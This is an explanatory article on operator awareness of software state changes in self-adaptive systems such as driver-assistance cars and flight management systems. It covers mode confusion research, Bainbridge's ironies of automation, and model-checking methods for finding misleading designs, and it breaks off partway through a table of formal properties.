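# Operator Awareness of Software State Changes in Autonomous Systems

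## What changes inside a self-managing system, and what must its operator know?

Operator awareness of software state changes is a topic in human factors research and software engineering. It concerns whether operators, the people who supervise an automated system and may have to intervene, know what its software is doing when they need to step in. Operators include drivers of partly automated cars, airline pilots, ships' watch officers and remote assistants.

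An operator's task is harder when the software changes after they have learned to use it, as it often does. A car may turn off its steering assistance when rain hides the lane markings, change its following distance after some weeks of use, or receive new software from the manufacturer overnight. A system's configuration is the set of functions, parameters and software versions in force at a given moment. A state change is any change in the configuration that alters how the system behaves or what it requires of the operator. An adaptation is a state change that the system makes by itself to meet its goals, and a system that adapts while it runs is self-managing. Most of the research literature calls such systems "self-adaptive".

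### Two parts: one drives, one reconfigures

The idea of self-managing systems came from computer administration. In 2003 IBM warned that companies' computing systems were becoming too complex for even skilled administrators to install, tune and maintain. To relieve people of these details, the researchers Kephart and Chess proposed that people set high-level objectives and leave the rest to the software. An administrator doesn't need to know that servers rebalanced their load overnight, but a driver who may have to take the wheel within seconds needs to know what the car's software has changed.

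In *Software Engineering of Self-Adaptive Systems*, Weyns sets two conditions for calling a system self-adaptive. Seen from outside, it must handle changes in its surroundings, in itself and in its goals with little or no human help, and internally it must have two distinct parts. The managed system does the job, which in a car means steering, accelerating and braking. The managing system monitors the managed system and its surroundings, and changes the configuration when the goals require it.

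Diemert and Weber (2022) point out in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* that self-adaptation is a different property from autonomy. A delivery robot that finds its own way along the pavement with one fixed configuration is autonomous but not self-adaptive, while an adaptive thermostat can be self-adaptive with very little autonomy. So a car that needs constant supervision can still reconfigure itself a good deal.

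### An example car

An imaginary car has three driver-assistance features that manufacturers already sell. Cruise control holds a chosen speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead. Hands-on steering assistance adds lane centring, but the driver must keep their hands on the wheel. On mapped motorways, a hands-free mode allows the driver to let go of the wheel, but they must keep watching the road.

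Hands-free mode needs both lane lines in view. If one of them fades, the car falls back to hands-on steering. If dirt covers the camera, steering assistance ends altogether and cruise control continues on radar. Above 80 mph, hands-free mode gives way to hands-on steering, and above 65 mph, cruise control no longer brakes for stationary vehicles. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports both thresholds for a real car, the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The example car can also adapt its cruise control to the driver's habits. The manufacturer regularly sends it new software remotely (over-the-air updates), which may change how the car drives.

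Engineers usually describe such features by level, following SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 1, the car controls either steering or speed, as with cruise control alone. At Level 2, partial automation, it controls both, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may do other things but must take over when asked. A takeover is a transfer of control from the automation to the human, at the request of either.

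The example car never goes beyond Level 2. Its hands-on and hands-free modes are both Level 2, so the car can change what the driver's hands must do without changing level. Emergency braking is also independent of level, since a car at any level may have it. The NTSB found that a Mach-E driver could disable automatic emergency braking and still use hands-free mode, so neither the level nor the mode's name shows whether emergency braking is on.

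### One adaptation, from sensor to new configuration

In most research designs, the managing system is a loop of four steps around a shared store of knowledge. The loop is usually called MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. Suppose the example car is in hands-free mode at 60 mph when it reaches a stretch of worn road paint.

1. Monitor. The software collects the camera's readings and updates its model of the current situation in the knowledge store: the left lane line, clear a moment ago, now appears in only a few frames.
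2. Analyse. It checks the situation against the goals. One goal is that hands-free steering runs only with both lines in view, and the car no longer meets it. The analyser therefore generates candidate configurations, which Diemert and Weber call adaptation options: hands-on steering guided by the right-hand line, cruise control alone, or a controlled stop.
3. Plan. The planner selects the option that best serves the goals, here hands-on steering, and works out how to get there: sound a chime, change the icon, wait for hands on the wheel, then swap the steering rules.
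4. Execute. The executor carries out those steps on the managed system. The loop then begins again from the new configuration.

For an adaptation to be safe, Diemert and Weber require that neither the new configuration nor the steps leading to it contribute to a hazard. Weyns adds that these steps must not interfere with the system's regular activity, which has to pause for them. A server can pause, but a car in a bend at 60 mph cannot stop steering. The plan must therefore specify who steers during the change, and that depends on whether the driver has understood the car's chime.

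Actual designs differ from the textbook loop. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* describes a low-cost research vehicle that restores its own camera-based navigation. The 2026 design runs all four steps inside the ordinary control cycle because a separate managing program would take too much time and computing power. For autonomous ships, *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) describes an extra step that checks whether an adaptation meets all safety requirements.

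The textbook loop does not include the operator, so the chime in the example is there only because a designer put it into the plan. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, note that the loop typically runs without human intervention, although people can take part in some of its functions. Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, treat the omission as a defect. They cite a literature review which found that the models such systems keep of themselves while running rarely include human factors such as user interaction or situational awareness. They propose involving the operator in every step, and illustrate this with worked examples from a fleet of rescue drones. Monitoring also gathers the operator's workload and response times, analysis feeds live views of what the machine is doing and why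 it made earlier decisions, and planning informs the operator of what the machine will do next.

In the ordinary loop, the knowledge store may hold an accurate account of the new configuration and the reason for it, while the operator sees only a small icon.

### Five kinds of state change

The example car can change in five ways, which differ a good deal in how easily a driver could notice them.

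| Kind of change | In the example car | How fast | Announcement | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode switch | Hands-free mode gives way to hands-on steering when a lane line fades | About a second | Chime and a new icon | Easy, once both lines are back |
| Loss of a function | Steering assistance ends when dirt covers the camera; braking for stationary vehicles ends above 65 mph | About a second | Message for the steering, none for the braking | Automatic, once the camera is clean or the speed drops |
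| Retuned parameter | Cruise control lowers its target speed at a new speed-limit sign | Seconds | A changed number on the display | Automatic, at the next sign |
| Learned behaviour | The gap to the vehicle ahead drifts towards the driver's own habit | Days or weeks | None for each small change | Partial: the driver can switch the feature off |
| Update | A new version adds lane-change assistance | Overnight | Release notes | None |

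A mode is a named state in which the system follows particular rules and responds to inputs in a particular way. The switch at the worn paint is an indirect mode change, one that happens without any action by the operator. The switch at 80 mph is a borderline case because the driver presses the accelerator, but does so to overtake rather than to change mode.

Cars on sale routinely make such switches. According to Chevrolet's *Troubleshooting issues with Super Cruise*, select 2026 and 2027 models combine cruise control, hands-on steering assistance and Super Cruise, a hands-free mode. If the driver turns on Super Cruise on a road outside the hands-free network, the car provides hands-on assistance instead, provided the driver has enabled that feature. A green icon means that the car is centring itself with the driver's hands on the wheel, and only a green light bar means that the driver may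 let go. Hyundai's *Highway Driving Assist Operation* describes a system that also signals its state largely by colour, with green for operating, grey for standby and blinking white while the driver presses the accelerator.

Losses of function are just as ordinary, but they vary far more in how noticeable they are to the driver. If Hyundai's highway assistance cancels because the driver has ignored the hands-off warning, the car holds its speed below 40 mph and will slow with traffic but not accelerate. The driver also gets a message and a continuous warning sound, according to Hyundai's *HDA Basic Function Operation*. Losses caused by fading lane lines are less noticeable. Kia's *Highway Driving Assist malfunction* warns that steering assistance may stop temporarily when the camera cannot detect the lines, and that drivers in noisy surroundings may not hear the system's warning sounds. A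 loss can also be partial. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) put drivers in a modified Volvo that kept controlling its speed when it could no longer detect the markings it needed to steer. This sort of loss is easy to miss because much of the car's behavior stays the same.

The Mach-E's 65 mph rule is even harder for a driver to notice. Above that speed, its cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told NTSB that it chose this rule to avoid false alarms, in which the car brakes hard for a sign or a bridge support. That reason is reasonable, but the owner's manual warns of the system's limits only in general terms and does not mention this one.

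Retuning a parameter changes how a function works but leaves every function in place. The Mach-E's optional speed assistance does a version of this when it detects speed limits from map data and the camera and adjusts the cruising speed to match, with a tolerance the driver chooses. Research vehicles take retuning further. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes a failure from a degradation, in which a component performs less well but still does its job. Its model predicts whether a vehicle with weakened or failed actuators, the parts that turn commands into movement, can still stay close enough to its intended path. A car with such a model could take bends more slowly because one actuator had weakened. The driver would feel the lower speed but have no obvious way to guess the cause.

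Some cars on sale now learn from their drivers in a limited way. In 2019, Hyundai Motor Group announced plans for a cruise control that learns the driver's patterns. Kia's *Based on driving style*, from a 2026 manual, describes a cruise control that continuously learns the driver's following distance, acceleration and reaction speed, but only while the driver, rather than the system, is driving. The driver can switch the feature off with a long press of a button. The displayed levels for distance, acceleration and responsiveness then stay the same, but the manual cautions that the actual control may differ, so a driver who checks the display carefully could still misjudge how the car will behave.

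An update is a state change but not an adaptation, because the manufacturer makes it. It can replace the managed system, the managing system or both, and so change the rules by which the car later adapts. Tesla's *Software Updates* describes a process that requires little from the driver. If automatic installation is on, the car installs new software at 2 a.m. when it is parked at home with more than 10% charge. Some updates take about half an hour. The phone app announces the scheduled installation, release notes appear on the touchscreen afterwards, and the owner cannot go back to the previous version. Some updates change how a car drives. In notes filed with the US road safety regulator in 2025, Ford lists lane-change assistance and repositioning within the lane among the features of a new version of its hands-free system.

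Mode switches, lost functions and updates are therefore everyday events in cars on sale. Retuning is common where a simple rule governs it, and learning is available for driving style. The full loop, in which software compares several configurations and works out a plan on the road, is still mostly limited to research. The European project behind the ship example was still in its early phase in 2025.

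Engineers seem to have done most of the analysing and planning for production cars in advance, leaving the cars with rules such as "above 80 mph, require hands". A complete manual could list such rules, but not the configurations of a system that composes its plans as it runs. Li and colleagues survey proposals to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for this kind of planning.

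### What the operator needs to know

The operator needs to know only the part of the configuration that affects what the machine will do next and what it relies on a person to do. In an example from Diemert and Weber, a delivery robot's voice control adjusts to the local accent. The change is unlikely to affect the robot's steering, so its supervisor can ignore it.

That understanding is the operator's mental model. It includes what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Mode awareness is the part of the model that covers which mode is active, what that mode does, and what it leaves to the operator. In the example car, a driver with good mode awareness knows that hands-free mode is on, that it will end above 80 mph, and that they must still watch the road.

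Every feature adds to what an operator must know and track. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods point out that flexible technology offers many ways of carrying out a task, but requires supervisors to know more about the system and to keep track of which mode it is in. These demands are separate, since a driver can study the system's rules at home but has to follow the current mode continuously while watching traffic.

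A faulty mental model may do no harm for months. On an empty, well-marked motorway, the example car behaves in much the same way in hands-on and hands-free mode, so a driver who has confused the two sees no sign of the mistake. The mistake becomes apparent in an automation surprise, when the system does something its operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator did expect, such as braking.

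### Three errors, and overreliance

The simplest error is to be wrong about which mode is active. The driver of the example car speeds up to pass a lorry, crosses 80 mph and leaves their hands in their lap because they have not noticed that the car now requires hands on the wheel. Kim and colleagues cite on-road research from 2020 in which drivers thought the automation was on when it was off and they were responsible for driving.

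*A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* distinguishes "mode confusion", which is believing that the car is in a different mode, from "mode error", which is carrying out an action suited to the wrong mode. According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the current mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes. One example of such a system is a car in which the same button starts hands-free driving on one road and hands-on assistance on another.

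An operator can also know the mode and be mistaken about what it does. At 70 mph, the driver sees from the icon that cruise control is on, but wrongly expects it to brake for a stationary car. A larger icon would not help, because the driver already knows the mode. Operators misunderstand even simple systems in this way. In a 2003 simulator experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, some participants predicted that the car would not accelerate even though its adaptive cruise control was active.

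An operator may also be unaware that a function exists, which is different from confusing two known modes. Suppose an update lets the example car shift sideways within its lane, and the driver has skipped the release notes. When the car first edges to the left, nothing in the driver's mental model explains the movement, so the driver may well take it for a fault and steer against it.

Kim and colleagues use "mode confusion" for a wide range of these difficulties, including uncertainty about the driver's role. The term is more useful if it means only a false belief about which mode is active or who is responsible for what, because that separates problems that need different remedies. A clearer display can correct a false belief about the current mode, while ignorance of a rule or a function calls for instruction or a design with fewer hidden rules.

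Overreliance differs from all three errors: it means trusting the automation with more than it can do, or failing to monitor it, even when the operator knows the mode. A driver may know that hands-free mode demands constant attention and still spend a minute on the navigation screen, because the car has driven without trouble every day for a year. The NTSB found this kind of overreliance in a fatal crash in San Antonio in 2024. More information about the mode might not change such a driver's behaviour, since the problem is inattention.

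A driver who looks away at 70 mph may have grown complacent or may sincerely believe that the car brakes for everything in its path, and it can be hard to tell which. Telling the driver about the 65 mph rule would distinguish the two, because only the mistaken driver would have a new reason to look up. That test is no longer possible after a crash. The monitoring module in the San Antonio car had recorded the driver's gaze five times a second, which is good evidence of where the driver was looking but very little evidence of what the driver believed the car would do.

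## Why do operators miss a change of state?

An operator can miss a change of state by looking elsewhere when the display changes, or by seeing the new indication but not understanding it. Both failures depend on the operator's mental model, because people tend to look where they expect a change and to interpret what they see according to what they already believe.

### How a mental model forms

Drivers' first mental model comes from instruction and is often poor. In *Who's in charge?*, Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2020) took 20 drivers onto roads around San Francisco for about 90 minutes each, in a modified Volvo with two automated modes. One was a Level 2 system. The researchers presented the other as Level 4, meaning the car needs no help from the driver under set conditions, but a test driver was steering from the back seat with hidden controls. Beforehand, each participant received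 written and spoken explanations of both modes, including who was responsible in each. Only two of the 20 later correctly identified the driver as responsible at Level 2 and the car at Level 4.

Most participants felt responsible in both modes, partly because they were sitting in the driver's seat. This is a cautious error, and it may reflect a sense of moral duty more than a belief about the machine. A few made the more dangerous mistake of thinking they did not need to intervene because the Level 2 steering was so good.

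Names also create expectations. In *I don't know if I use it*, Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026) reviewed 22 studies of what shapes drivers' mental models, then reanalysed 838 drivers' survey answers about three assistance features. Drivers gave the answer quoted in the title most often about adaptive cruise control. The researchers suspect that brand names such as "Smart Cruise" and "Intelligent Cruise", and the feature's resemblance to ordinary cruise control, confuse drivers about what to expect, but the survey did not test this.

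Experience made a clearer difference. About 11% of those who drove less than 5,000 km a year did not know whether they used adaptive cruise control, compared with just under 7% of the whole sample. The 11% was only 22 people, and the survey could not detect anyone who was confidently wrong. Regular driving plausibly teaches people which features they have, but it is much harder to learn from experience where a feature stops working.

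Suppose the driver of the example car believes that cruise control brakes for anything in its path. Each time the car slows for a vehicle ahead, the driver becomes a little surer of this. Under the true rule, the car ignores stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph, but it would still have slowed each time because the vehicles ahead were moving. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. The car's slowing was equally likely under both rules, so even a thousand uneventful trips provide no evidence for the driver's version over the true one. The driver could discover the difference only by encountering a stationary vehicle at high speed, and the first such encounter may end in a crash.

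A visible mismatch corrects a driver's understanding only if the driver notices it. *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) combines four studies: a survey in four countries, a study of everyday driving followed by interviews, and two on-road experiments with simulated automation. In the resulting theory, drivers build their understanding from what the car does and displays, but their earlier experiences and beliefs also influence which of those signals they take in. A driver who is sure that nothing has changed has little reason to glance at the icon. The theory is a conceptual model, so it does not establish how strong this influence is.

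### Bainbridge and the operator who only watches

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the underlying problem, mainly in industrial plants: designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But watching gives the operator little chance to acquire the knowledge needed to take over. People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they forget what they seldom use. Classroom teaching is not enough without practice, because trainees have nothing to connect it to.

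An operator also needs time to work out what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas a driver who has to take over on a motorway may have a few seconds.

Long quiet periods make operators more likely to miss a change. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. The figure does not apply directly to driving, because the view of the road keeps changing. It fits the mode icon better, since the icon may look the same for an entire commute. Plant managers tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

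Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a soft tyre pulls the example car to the left, steering assistance can correct to the right and hold the lane, and the driver notices nothing until the correction reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The paper's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may require the most operator training. Airlines can pay for that training, but nobody requires car buyers to take it.

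### What Sarter and Woods found in the cockpit

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, airline pilots were moving to "glass cockpits", in which screens replaced many of the dials and a flight management system could fly a programmed route from take-off to landing. The system had many modes, and some changed without a command from the crew. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) used a survey, observation of training and a simulator experiment to study how well pilots kept track of the modes.

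The survey went to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 (15%) replied. About two thirds of them agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Their examples included 28 reports of mode changes that nobody had commanded. Most often, the pilot had set a fixed rate of climb or descent, the airspeed had moved out of its target range as a result, and the system had switched to a mode that protects the airspeed, which could change the rate of climb or descent dramatically. Another 14 reports concerned modes that pilots rarely used. Because few pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to do so, the survey is better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how often they occur.

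Pilots in ten crews observed during training soon learned the basic operations. By the later sessions, their errors and questions were mostly about how the modes worked together.

Twenty pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience of glass cockpits, about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. The researchers built in events to expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge and asked them questions in quiet moments. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route, but the pilots did much worse in unusual situations.

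One question was about abandoning a take-off at 40 knots. During take-off the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the thrust levers forward. Below 64 knots it will push them forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step when they described the procedure. One of the four who included it thought it was standard procedure but did not know what it was for.

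The researchers also cut off the simulated radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that a pointer and some guidance bars disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, although they were looking straight at that display.

Experience helped with some of the gaps in pilots' knowledge. None of the six trainees could say what would happen if they climbed too steeply in the fixed-rate mode, whereas nine of the 14 experienced pilots could. But many gaps remained after a thousand hours of flying, and some pilots had been unaware of them. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

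The take-off result needs some caution because the pilots only described what they would do. Two said they would hold the levers back by hand "just in case", and others might have felt the levers move in a real aircraft. The sample was also small and made up of volunteers. Even so, the experiment revealed false beliefs that the pilots had had no occasion to discover on routine flights.

### Why the displays did not correct them

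Sarter and Woods attributed most of pilots' trouble noticing changes of state to gaps in their mental models and weak feedback from the automation, and each problem made the other worse.

The feedback was weak because the cockpit displays scattered the necessary data over several screens and pages, so a pilot had to find the pieces, combine them and work out what they implied. Much of the data consisted of mode names. For example, the label "THR HOLD" appears at 64 knots during take-off. It means the pilot can now move the thrust levers without the autothrottle pushing them back, but a pilot must already know this rule to understand the label. The example car's cruise control icon has the same weakness, since it shows nothing about stationary vehicles.

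Changes that the operator did not initiate are also easy to miss, because nothing prompts the operator to look for them. Someone who presses a button expects a result and looks for it, but an indirect mode change gives no such cue. Pilots check the mode display when they expect a change, rather than watching it throughout a flight. A pilot who doesn't know that the system can switch modes by itself therefore doesn't look at the right moment, misses the switch, and so never learns that such switches happen. Mode changes are also harder to notice because they cluster in the climb and descent, when crews are busiest.

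Misunderstandings of rare modes go uncorrected because operators can avoid using those modes. Pilots in the studies relied on a few familiar methods and switched to simpler controls when the situation became complicated. This is often sensible, but it leaves them unpractised in the unfamiliar modes, which they may first need in an emergency. Pilots also do not always apply what they know. After the flight, some could describe how the autothrottle behaves during take-off, but they had not used that knowledge when they had to consider abandoning the take-off.

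### Out of the loop

Mica Endsley, an American engineer, placed these problems within a broader account of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. People who control a machine themselves are "in the loop" because each action produces feedback that guides the next. When automation takes over, they drop out of the loop and their awareness declines.

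In slides from 2000, Endsley's company, SA Technologies, listed three sources of the decline: lapses in monitoring, changes in feedback, and the difference between active and passive processing. Feedback changes because automation can remove cues that operators used without thinking, such as the movement of a lever or the sound of an engine. Passive processing matters because a person who has to choose the next action needs to work out what is happening, while someone who is only watching can look in the right direction and still take in less.

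A recent driving experiment fits this account. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which people drove about six kilometres in a simulator, with or without automation. Those with automation rated their own situation awareness higher but travelled further before reacting to hazards, both foreseeable ones, such as a car with its indicator on, and sudden ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. The drive was too short for half an hour of boredom to explain the result. However, the hazards were on the road, not in the software, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about whether drivers would notice a state change.

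The drivers' high opinion of their own awareness is the more worrying finding, because people who feel well informed are unlikely to look for what they have missed.

### Why an adaptive machine is harder to learn

What an operator learns about a self-managing system in one configuration can be false in the next, so their knowledge may not accumulate as it can with a fixed machine.

In March, the example car keeps a two-second gap. Over several weeks the driver learns how hard it brakes when somebody cuts in, and when to step in. By June the software has adjusted to the driver's habits and shortened the gap to a second and a half, but the driver's sense of when to intervene is still based on how the car behaved in March. The uneventful trips have made the driver more confident, and because each adjustment was too small to feel, the driver cannot tell which trips are still evidence of how the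 car behaves now.

Adaptation also makes the camouflage Bainbridge described a design goal. A managing system is meant to keep the service running when conditions deteriorate, and the more smoothly it does so, the less the operator sees of the configurations it passes through. Rare configurations appear only under the conditions that require them, when it is difficult for the operator to study them.

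The survey by Sarter and Woods contains some evidence of how differences between software versions affect learned skill. Pilots sent in 54 reports of problems with entering data, many of them because three slightly different versions of the flight management software were in use at the same time. One version rejected an entry format that another accepted, and its message, "Invalid Entry", did not help pilots find the right format. Some of these episodes contributed to aircraft violating their altitude limits. The error message did let pilots know at once that something was wrong, whereas a driver gets no such message when a car starts following the vehicle ahead more closely than it used to.

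That evidence concerns differences between versions, and none of these studies followed operators through a series of adaptations. The claim that adaptive systems are harder to learn therefore rests mostly on general research on learning. The inference is reasonable, but the size of the effect in cars is unknown.

### Does "lost awareness" explain anything?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue in *Human factors and folk models* that attributing an accident to the operator's complacency or loss of situation awareness substitutes one label for another. Suppose a driver fails to notice that hands-free mode has ended, and crashes. An investigator infers from the crash that the driver had lost awareness, then cites the loss of awareness as the reason for the crash. This reasoning is circular and doesn't explain why the driver missed the change. Dekker and Hollnagel call such concepts folk models,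 and add that they are hard to falsify and that people easily stretch them to cover too many situations.

Complacency is hard to establish as the reason an operator missed a change of state, because checking a reliable system only now and then can be a sensible use of attention. To call an operator complacent, an investigator needs some standard for how often the operator should have looked, and after a crash any amount of looking that missed the problem will seem too little.

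In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust against the charge of circularity. They cited a large body of experiments that had measured all three through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance, so a researcher can find poor awareness without first observing a poor result. If so, claims about awareness can turn out to be false and are not circular.

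The objection holds against many accident reports but is much weaker against experiments. Sixteen pilots gave the wrong procedure for abandoning a take-off, so the evidence for their false belief came from their answers, not from an accident. The pilot who gave the right procedure without knowing the reason for it shows that someone with a faulty model can still answer correctly.

The reply also has a weakness, because different measures of awareness can conflict. In the Macquarie experiment, drivers' ratings of themselves conflicted with their reactions. Endsley's best-known test avoids self-ratings by freezing a simulation, blanking the displays and asking the pilot about the situation. Sarter and Woods objected that such questions can remind pilots of what is relevant. They considered situation awareness "just a label" for several mental activities, including directing attention and keeping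 track of what is influencing the machine, and wanted researchers to study those activities directly.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) widen their earlier criticism in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, arguing that the field of human factors treats human variability as a liability, even though people's ability to improvise keeps imperfectly designed systems working. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which had software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Pilots and airlines did not know this software existed, so it would be misleading to say that the pilots "lost awareness" of it.

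A good explanation of a missed change of state identifies what the operator believed, where the belief came from and which signal could have corrected it. For example, an investigator can check whether a driver expected the car to brake for a stationary lorry because it had braked for every vehicle in two years and the manual did not mention the exception.

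## Which design features make an operator lose track, and can they be found before use?

Some designs mislead almost anyone who uses them, and engineers can look for the misleading features before the system is built. They can write one description of the system and another of what an operator would plausibly believe about it, then have a computer search for a situation in which the two don't match. They can also check the system's description alone for features that make its behaviour hard to predict.

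### Running the system against the operator's version of it

Both descriptions are state machines, which are lists of states with rules for which input moves the system from one state to another. Cruise control fits this form well because it has a few modes and a few buttons, pedals and sensor readings that switch between them. An operator's mental model can take the same form, usually with fewer states, because people leave out details they don't need.

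*Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) gives a small example in which a machine has four modes but the user knows of only three. The inputs can be thought of as two buttons, a and b, and each press produces a visible output (x, y or z). If the user presses a four times, the machine produces x, y, z, x, as the user expects. If the user presses a, b, a, a, they expect the same outputs, but the machine produces x, y, z, z. The second press put the machine into the mode the user doesn't know about, but the output didn't differ from what they expected until the fourth press.

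A person testing the machine would find this problem only by pressing b at the right moment. A model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, tries every possible sequence. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) applied a model checker to an error from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators.

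In that error, a captain had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. Setting this altitude on the autopilot armed a "capture" function, which would level the aircraft off there. Seconds after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode that begins the levelling-off, and this disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode. With capture disarmed, the autopilot would no longer stop the climb at 5,000 feet. The aircraft passed that altitude climbing at about 4,000 feet a minute and levelled off at about 5,500 feet, after the captain stepped in. The only lasting sign of the danger was that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from a small window.

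Rushby's model of this autopilot has just two variables: the pitch mode, which determines how the aircraft climbs or levels off, and whether capture is armed. The mental model has one variable, the pilot's belief about capture. The pilot assumes that capture, once armed, stays on until the aircraft reaches its altitude or the pilot cancels it. The two descriptions agree as long as the following holds:

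the pilot believes capture is on ⇔ (capture is armed or the levelling-off mode is active)

The program found the captain's sequence of actions in 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s desktop computer. The software safety researcher Nancy Leveson and a colleague, Palmer, had examined the same design by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When this change was added to the model, the program found that a pilot who pressed the altitude-hold button during the climb would unintentionally cancel the capture. Correcting this exposed another surprise, and the search found no more after one further change.

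Rushby then added a rule that can reverse the pilot's belief at any moment, to represent a forgetful pilot. With a light showing whether capture was armed, the pilot's own actions never caused a surprise, provided the pilot looked at the light before touching the controls. Real pilots may not look, for the reasons Sarter and Woods found.

The method's weak point is the mental model, which nobody can observe directly. Rushby takes it from training material or from what a pilot would naturally expect. The search can therefore show that a design would mislead an operator with a plausible mental model, but not what any actual operator believes.

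### Six flaws that mislead operators

In 1997, Leveson and colleagues listed six kinds of design feature that can lead to mode confusion. In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues later used the list to examine an aircraft's flight management software. The table illustrates each kind of feature with the example car.

| Flaw | Meaning | In the example car |
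|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | One display or control means different things in different modes | The same green icon appears in both steering modes |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Similar situations call for different actions by the operator | The car brakes for a stationary lorry at 60 mph but leaves it to the driver at 70 |
| Indirect mode change | The mode changes without a command | Hands-free mode ends when a lane line fades |
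| Limits on operator authority | The system ignores or overrides a command under some conditions | The driver presses the hands-free button, but nothing happens because a lane line is missing |
| Unintended side effect | A command does more than the operator meant | Accelerating past 80 mph to overtake also ends hands-free mode |
| Lack of feedback | The operator gets no sign of a change that matters | Nothing on the display changes at 65 mph |

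Rodriguez and colleagues examined partly fictional flight software based on the pilot's guide for the MD-11 airliner. They modelled the software's behaviour, what a pilot would expect of it, and the steps of the pilot's task. They then compared the three models for the descent, the phase with the most accidents and incidents.

One result was an indirect mode change with poor feedback. If the aircraft is descending too fast to meet a speed limit at an upcoming altitude, the software levels it off until its speed falls to three knots below the limit, then resumes the descent. A message about the speed limit appears and later disappears, but the flight mode display does not change, so the pilot has no direct way to know that the mode has changed.

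They also found inconsistent behaviour. When the aircraft is more than five knots above the target speed, the message "ADD DRAG" appears and the pilot must use the speed brakes. When it is more than five knots below, "REDUCE DRAG" appears, but the pilot doesn't have to do anything, because the software will add thrust itself if the speed falls further. A pilot could reasonably read both messages as instructions.

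Comparing the guide with the software revealed more problems. For example, the two differed on what triggers the change from cruise to early descent. A similar comparison for the Ford Mustang Mach-E might have caught the missing 65 mph rule before owners received the manual.

Rodriguez and colleagues leave human factors experts to decide which of the flaws matter. Leveson's group has kept working on the problem, and in 2023 Bishop, Harrington and colleagues adapted a hazard analysis method to it in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*. A list of flaws helps an inspector know what to look for, but not whether they have found every instance.

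### Four properties that a computer can check

*Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2020) defines four properties in logic so that a model checker can find every violation. Each property holds only if a system is free of one kind of flaw. Byrnes and Sturton set aside side effects and lack of feedback, which depend on things other than the rules for changing mode. They include nondeterminism, meaning that the same circumstances can lead to different modes, where Rodriguez and colleagues list ambiguous interfaces.

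In their notation, *m* is the current mode and *m*′ is the next one. The driver's input is *u*, which equals nil if the driver does nothing, and *e* is input from the surroundings, such as the vehicle ahead slowing down. *v* contains all the system's internal variables, including timers, and *v̂* contains only those the driver can see. In their cruise control model, the driver can see only the speed. Three of the properties compare two copies of the same car, numbered 1 and 2, and require them to end up in the same mode.

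| Property | In symbols | In words | What the operator must track if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mode changes only | *u*₁ = nil → *m*₁′ = *m*₁ | If the driver does nothing, the mode stays the same | Every internal variable and every change in the surroundings |
| Determinism | *m*₁ = *m*₂ ∧ *u*₁ = *u*₂ ∧ *e*₁ = *e*₂ ∧ *v*₁ = *v*₂ → *m*₁′ = *m*₂′ | The mode, the driver's input, the surroundings and all internal variables together settle the next mode | No amount of tracking is enough; the operator has to learn the mode from the display |
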